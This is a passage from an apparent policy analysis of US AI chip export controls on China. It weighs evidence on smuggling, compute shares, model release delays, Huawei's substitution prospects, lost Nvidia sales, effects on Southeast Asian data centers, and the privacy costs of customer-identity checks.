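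The claim was doubtful by 2024, when several newspapers had interviewed sellers and seen photographs of the goods, though Nvidia could still call that evidence unverified. It became untenable in December 2025, when prosecutors announced that Hsu had pleaded guilty to smuggling chips in the Houston case. Gigabyte has since used its own delivery records to trace a rack in Shanghai. According to one of the lawmakers who questioned him, Huang himself acknowledged in December 2026 that some American AI chips had reached China.

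Nvidia's supporters argue more narrowly that the company may have had no verified evidence of diversion and can't follow every product after the sale. That may be true of many sales, but a company that doesn't look for diversion won't find much evidence of it, and American law gives chip firms little reason to look. Grunewald and Fist explain that an exporter commits a crime only if it breaks the rules willfully, and that BIS is reportedly reluctant to impose civil penalties on companies that didn't know of a violation.

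Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, may not have had all the relevant information either. According to *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter’s Transcribed Interview* (2026), a summary by the House Foreign Affairs Committee's Republican majority, Teter believes that Huang withheld information from him. If he is right, he could have repeated the claim in good faith.

When Lava found the 32 chips at China Telecom, Nvidia disputed that the find was significant and pointed to the tens of millions of its processors running in approved countries. Smuggled chips, at 660,000 H100-equivalents, are about 3% of the world's AI chips, but they make up about a third of China's AI computing power, which the export rules are meant to limit.

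## Do the controls slow restricted developers, and what do they cost others?

Chinese AI developers have far less computing power than American ones and often pay more for it, yet their best models are only months behind. People draw different conclusions from this because they disagree about whether export controls are meant to deny Chinese companies compute, raise its price or gain time for American developers.

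| Aim | Evidence of success | Evidence of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Deny compute | China's share of the world's AI compute stays small | Chinese companies get as much as they can use, by whatever route |
| Raise the cost | Chinese buyers pay more than others for the same computing | Prices in China match those elsewhere |
| Gain time | Chinese models reach a given level later than they would have without controls | Chinese models arrive just as soon |

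The controls can achieve one aim and miss another. For example, they can triple the price a start-up in Shanghai pays for a server without stopping it from getting one. Gaining time is the hardest aim to test, because nobody can observe how fast Chinese developers would have moved without controls.

### Compute in China and the United States

Nearly every advanced AI chip goes through a packaging plant in Taiwan, so Epoch AI could use customs records to estimate where the world's AI compute went. According to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), the United States has obtained 72% of that compute since 2022 and China about 10%. China received 18% of the chips by number, so its average chip was about 56% as powerful as the world average.

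The American share has grown from 60–63% in 2022–2024 to about 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026, according to Epoch AI's yearly figures as reported in Banyan Hill's investment newsletter, *Chart of the Week*.

Figures for single companies and data centers show the same gap. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* estimates that OpenAI alone had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s in 2025, nearly as many as the roughly 1.9 million in all of China. Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has the equivalent of about 81,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). That is 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

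These figures count chips by location, so they leave out what Chinese companies rent abroad. Including Western cloud access, ChinaTalk estimates that China has access to about 2.7 million H100-equivalents. A second ChinaTalk author added up the workloads of China's AI industry instead of its chips and got 2.8 million, without having seen the first estimate. *China's share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030* (Li, 2026) reports that Wu Hequan of the Chinese Academy of Engineering put China's share at 21%, against 46% for the United States. His figures seem to cover computing in general. China is well behind on all of these measures.

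Export controls account for only part of this gap, because American companies also have more money to spend. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. But Chinese developers aren't always short of money. According to leaked notes of a July 2026 investor meeting, reported in 聯合早報's *黃仁勳辭職風波加劇不確定性 中國AI大模型迎至暗時刻？*, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said a batch of Nvidia servers paid for itself in about ten months and that he would buy as many as he could at a reasonable price.

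Prices in China are no longer reasonable by that standard. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* reports that a server with eight H200s cost over $900,000 there in late 2026, about three times as much as a year earlier. If Liang's server tripled in price and earned the same income, it would take 30 months to pay for itself. Renting has become more expensive too. One source said a provider had proposed charging Moonshot AI, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models, 30% to 50% more upfront than a non-Chinese customer.

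This is good evidence that Chinese companies pay more, but US policy isn't the only reason. The United States has licensed H200 sales to China since January 2026, and about 600,000 of the chips are reportedly in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing is withholding approval for large imports.

### Late models and rationed access

In November 2026, DeepSeek introduced daily limits for free users and told them it had "insufficient computing power". Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Sets New Limits for Free Users Due to Insufficient Computing Power* (2026) reports that some reached the limit in less than two hours. ABC News' *China's new AI model halts new subscriptions as demand swamps capacity* (2026) reports that Moonshot had stopped accepting new subscribers in July, days after releasing Kimi K3, because demand had brought it close to capacity.

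Rationing alone is weak evidence that controls work. American clouds were also short of accelerators in 2026, and any company that gives away a popular service can run out of machines. The evidence is stronger when a company has customers and money but can't buy the hardware, as with DeepSeek, which released its V4 model in April. Capacity, a trade publication, reports that DeepSeek expected supply to stay tight until Huawei could make more of its Ascend 950 chips, and that American restrictions on chipmaking equipment were holding Huawei back.

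Chinese developers have also fallen behind schedule. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report based on unnamed sources, says that Z.AI missed its November 2026 release date for GLM-5.5 and that the new limits on renting could delay the model into 2027. Moonshot, which trains on rented chips, mostly abroad, released major models in July 2025, January 2026 and July 2026. At that pace, the next would arrive around January 2027, but one person who knows the company's operations now expects it around mid-2027.

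But these delays can't be blamed on export controls alone. One source attributed Z.AI's partly to American companies' efforts to prevent distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a more capable one. Anthropic said in September that it had observed nearly 200 million exchanges linked to suspected distillation, which it attributed to Chinese developers including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI. Moonshot has denied that Kimi K3 owes its performance to distillation. The forecasts for 2027 are better evidence of the effect of export controls, because they are based on the loss of rented compute. They could still be wrong, in part because Moonshot is looking for capacity in Europe.

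Companies that build products on existing models have noticed much less effect from the controls. Jia Zijian, founder of an education technology firm, told AFP that few such companies train their own models and that those that do can manage with weaker chips (*US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*, The Straits Times).

### Why a small gap between models proves little

The gap between the best American and Chinese models depends on the test. Heffernan (2026), in *United States vs China*, cites a Stanford figure of 2.7% on Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers. The evaluation company Artificial Analysis publishes an index that combines a range of harder tests. 聯合早報 reports that in late October 2026 the best American model scored 58 on this index and the best Chinese one, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 46. Many users may not notice that difference in a short conversation,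 but it can matter in a long programming task.

Heffernan also cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, which supports controls, that the American lead is 6.5 months, or 13 months without distillation. Either lead is shorter than the difference in compute would suggest. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the computing power used to train the most notable models has grown about 4.1-fold a year. If compute were all that mattered, a developer with a seventh of its rival's compute would be behind by

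log 7 ÷ log 4.1 ≈ 1.4 years

or about 17 months. Seven to one is the ratio between the two countries' shares since 2022, and individual companies differ. Still, the calculation leaves between 4 and 10 months for something other than compute to explain.

Critics of the controls argue that scarcity forced Chinese developers to make their models more efficient. Fortune (2026) makes this argument and quotes Jensen Huang's view that researchers who are short of compute "come up with extremely smart algorithms". DeepSeek's V4 has a design meant to get more out of limited compute, but Trivium China's *DeepSeek’s latest model underwhelms* (2026) judged that it still clearly lagged behind the leading American models. DeepSeek also publishes many of its methods, so developers with more chips can benefit from them too.

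Efficiency figures can mislead as well. DeepSeek's figure for training V3 is 2.788 million chip-hours, or less than $5.6 million at an assumed $2 per hour. Allen pointed out in testimony to Congress that this covers only the final, successful training run, not the hundreds of experiments before it. A company needs far more compute to find a good design than to train it once.

Another explanation is that the controls didn't reach much of the compute that mattered. The White House has said that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on Nvidia's GB300 servers in Thailand. Ryan Fedasiuk of the Foundation for American Innovation, who supports the November rule, cites research by a former OpenAI employee finding that nearly every leading Chinese model was trained on leading chips (Hindustan Times' *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use*). If so, Kimi K3 shows that the old rules had a gap,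 but it provides little evidence of how well Moonshot would do without those chips.

Comparing models also doesn't show how many people can use them. Two companies may have equally good models while one serves a billion users and the other turns subscribers away. The November rule is a better test of the controls than any ranking so far, because it cuts off a known source of compute on a known date. If Moonshot releases its next model on time in January, the rule has probably not affected its training. A delay until summer would suggest that it has, unless blocked distillation caused the delay.

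### Do the controls build up Huawei?

The most serious objection to the controls comes from *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America* (Castro, 2026), which accepts that they have delayed Chinese projects but expects them to leave the United States with a stronger competitor in the long run. Daniel Castro is the president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank with corporate supporters. He argues that Chinese companies invest in alternatives because they can't plan a billion-dollar data center around chips that the next regulation may bar them from buying. In his account, Huawei then gains customers and spends the income on research that improves its chips, while developers write software for them instead of for Nvidia's.

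Many people in China agree that the controls have this effect. Bob Chen, a venture capitalist in Shanghai, told AFP that the controls were "a huge boost" to domestic replacements. DeepSeek is reportedly training its next flagship models on Huawei chips, and Alibaba says it is training its next Qwen models on its own chips.

Supporters reply that China had chosen self-sufficiency long before the controls. The government set up a national investment fund for chips in 2014, and its "Made in China 2025" plan of 2015 aimed to have 70% of core components made in China within ten years. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* reports that Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, has since described a network of more than 2,000 companies working towards 70% self-sufficiency in semiconductors by 2028. The Institute for Progress argues that Beijing would create demand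 for Huawei even if American chips were freely available, for example by keeping them out of critical infrastructure.

Beijing's recent decisions support this reply. China restricted imports of the H20 after Washington had allowed sales again, and is now holding back the H200. Lifting American controls would therefore not return the whole Chinese market to Nvidia. Castro sees this resistance as a result of the controls, since Chinese agencies have learned not to rely on American supply. Both accounts may be partly right. The goal of self-reliance is older than the controls, but companies became much more willing to spend money on it once their supply was in doubt.

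Chinese companies' orders suggest they have not yet switched to Chinese chips by choice. Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese customers have ordered more than 6 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 cards, which are weak enough to export under the controls, although Nvidia can make at most about 3 million in 2027. Huawei's Ascend 910C outperforms most of the export-compliant cards that Chinese companies have been buying, but many buyers still prefer Nvidia's cards because their software runs on CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. People in the industry told the South China Morning Post that moving a leading model to Huawei's platform could add at least 50% to the time and cost.

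The bigger weakness in the substitution argument is that Chinese companies don't produce enough chips to meet demand. Huawei should make about 1.6 million AI chips in 2026, Alibaba and Baidu together about 1 million, and Cambricon 300,000. Total Chinese supply will be at most 3.5 million, including about 1 million made overseas, while demand is well over 5 million.

Those figures count chips, and Huawei's are less powerful than Nvidia's. In a forecast for 2028, Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 11 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei and to get 9 times as much computing power from each gigabyte:

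11 × 9 = 99

Huawei would then produce about 1% as much AI compute as Nvidia. Even if it smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of memory, it would reach only about 11%. Huawei hopes to catch up by stacking circuits, but its first AI chip with this design isn't due until 2030.

The forecast assumes that the separate controls on memory and chipmaking equipment hold. Those controls limit how many chips Huawei can make, while the controls on Nvidia's chips increase the number it could sell. Castro's argument would be much stronger if China could buy the equipment freely, and it may also become stronger with time. Paul Triolo, a technology policy expert at the consultancy Albright Stonebridge, thinks Chinese chipmakers could begin to keep up with demand in 2027 because they have had four years to develop replacements for the tools they lost (Pak 2026, *U.S. moves to prevent China from remotely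 accessing advanced semi-conductor chips*).

Selling more American chips would also help Chinese developers immediately. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that 3 million H200s would give China more AI computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. Washington would be accepting that gain in return for a later loss to Huawei that might not happen.

### Lost sales

Nvidia sold no H20s in China in the quarter to July 2025, after the US government began requiring a license, and its H20 revenue fell by $4 billion. Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive* reports that Nvidia's data center computing revenue fell by only 1%, to $33.8 billion. Other sales must have grown by about $3.7 billion, making up for nearly all of the loss.

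Supporters of controls use this to argue that restricting sales costs little while chips are scarce. According to IFP, making an H200 for China uses manufacturing capacity that could have made a newer chip for an American customer, so the United States loses more computing power than China gains. That argument depends on the shortage, because if TSMC had spare capacity, a chip that Nvidia couldn't sell in China would be a lost sale.

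The industry worries more about losing customers permanently. When the Biden administration published its Diffusion Rule in January 2025, Jason Oxman of the Information Technology Industry Council said it "threatens to fragment global supply chains" and would discourage the use of American technology. Nvidia's Ned Finkle said the rule "would do nothing to enhance U.S. security", according to FedScoop's *Biden administration unveils export controls on AI models, chips*. Both were objecting to limits on most of the world, but their point about reliability also applies to the narrower November rule, since a data center company in Thailand has seen the terms change three times in two years.

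### Data centers and the newly listed countries

The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes the November rule as coming with a "132-page manual". Fedasiuk doesn't expect the rule to cost data centers much, because companies should already know whom they serve and the check can be as simple as collecting basic customer information. That is plausible for an operator with five large tenants, but a provider with thousands of small accounts, some of them held by resellers, has to trace the owners of companies it has never dealt with. The cost will also be a larger share of a small provider's income.

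Losing Chinese tenants may hurt data center operators in Southeast Asia more than the paperwork does. Chinese technology companies have been their biggest customers, and Tencent alone has a deal with Oracle for 100,000 accelerators in the region. One Singapore-based group told the Financial Times that it was "difficult to find enough non-Chinese clients outside the US". Moonshot has reportedly abandoned a $150 million deal to use Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Indonesia.

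Lawful buyers in these countries may also have to wait, because BIS reviews each application individually, and a supplier may decide not to apply at all. The Financial Times reported on 26 November that Nvidia had told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand. If the report is accurate, Nvidia's instruction went further than the rule, which lets sellers apply for a license and exempts American-owned buyers. A Malaysian hospital group or university would then be unable to get servers that BIS might well have approved.

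Singapore and Malaysia have responded in public mainly by cooperating. Both governments said they were investigating whether servers routed through Malaysia had gone on to undeclared destinations, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). The Vanguard USA reports that Malaysia's trade minister said data centers would have to disclose their accelerator imports and power use. Malaysia has required export permits since 2025, but BIS has set no test for leaving the list, so it is unclear what more Malaysia must do. The case for listing Brazil is even less clear. Fedasiuk, who defends the rule, calls the country "the outlier" and can only suggest reasons for its inclusion.

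China objects to the policy as a whole. Its Foreign Ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, accused Washington of stretching the idea of national security and misusing export controls, and the Commerce Ministry warned of damage to trade rules and chip supply chains, according to The Thaiger's *Thailand among five countries facing new US AI chip restrictions*. The ministry also hinted at retaliation. Its warning about supply chains has some merit, since Nvidia's reported halt affects four countries that Washington doesn't regard as adversaries. But China also keeps out American chips when that helps its industry.

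### Identity and payment data

Customer checks collect information about every customer to find the few who are restricted. Under the November rule, the chip seller also keeps records of a data center's customer checks, according to National Law Review. A Malaysian start-up that rents 16 accelerators may therefore have its owners' names on file with a server maker in Taiwan. Business customers might also worry about competitors seeing these records, since a list of tenants shows who is developing AI and on what scale.

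Identity records also attract thieves. In May 2025, Coinbase disclosed that criminals had bribed support staff to copy customer data, including images of identity documents. The theft affected almost 70,000 people, who had provided those documents because the law required Coinbase to verify their identities.

Privacy advocates have a further objection when payments are on a public ledger. In December 2020, FinCEN proposed collecting names and addresses for transfers to self-hosted wallets. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argued that this would give the government much more information than the rule asked for, because linking a name to a Bitcoin address exposes every payment made with that address. One identity check on a tenant who pays for computing in crypto could therefore reveal years of donations, purchases and salaries. FinCEN withdrew the proposal in October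 2026, six weeks before BIS increased the checks on people who rent chips.

Supporters reply that customer checks are the only way to find out who uses the compute. ChinaTalk argues that without a know-your-customer scheme, the US government can't know how Chinese companies use rented chips or get around the existing rules. This is a good reason to check a tenant with 500 accelerators, but a weak reason to check a student with a single accelerator. BIS could reduce the loss of privacy by exempting small tenants and letting an independent auditor inspect the data center's records, so that the chip seller receives only the result.
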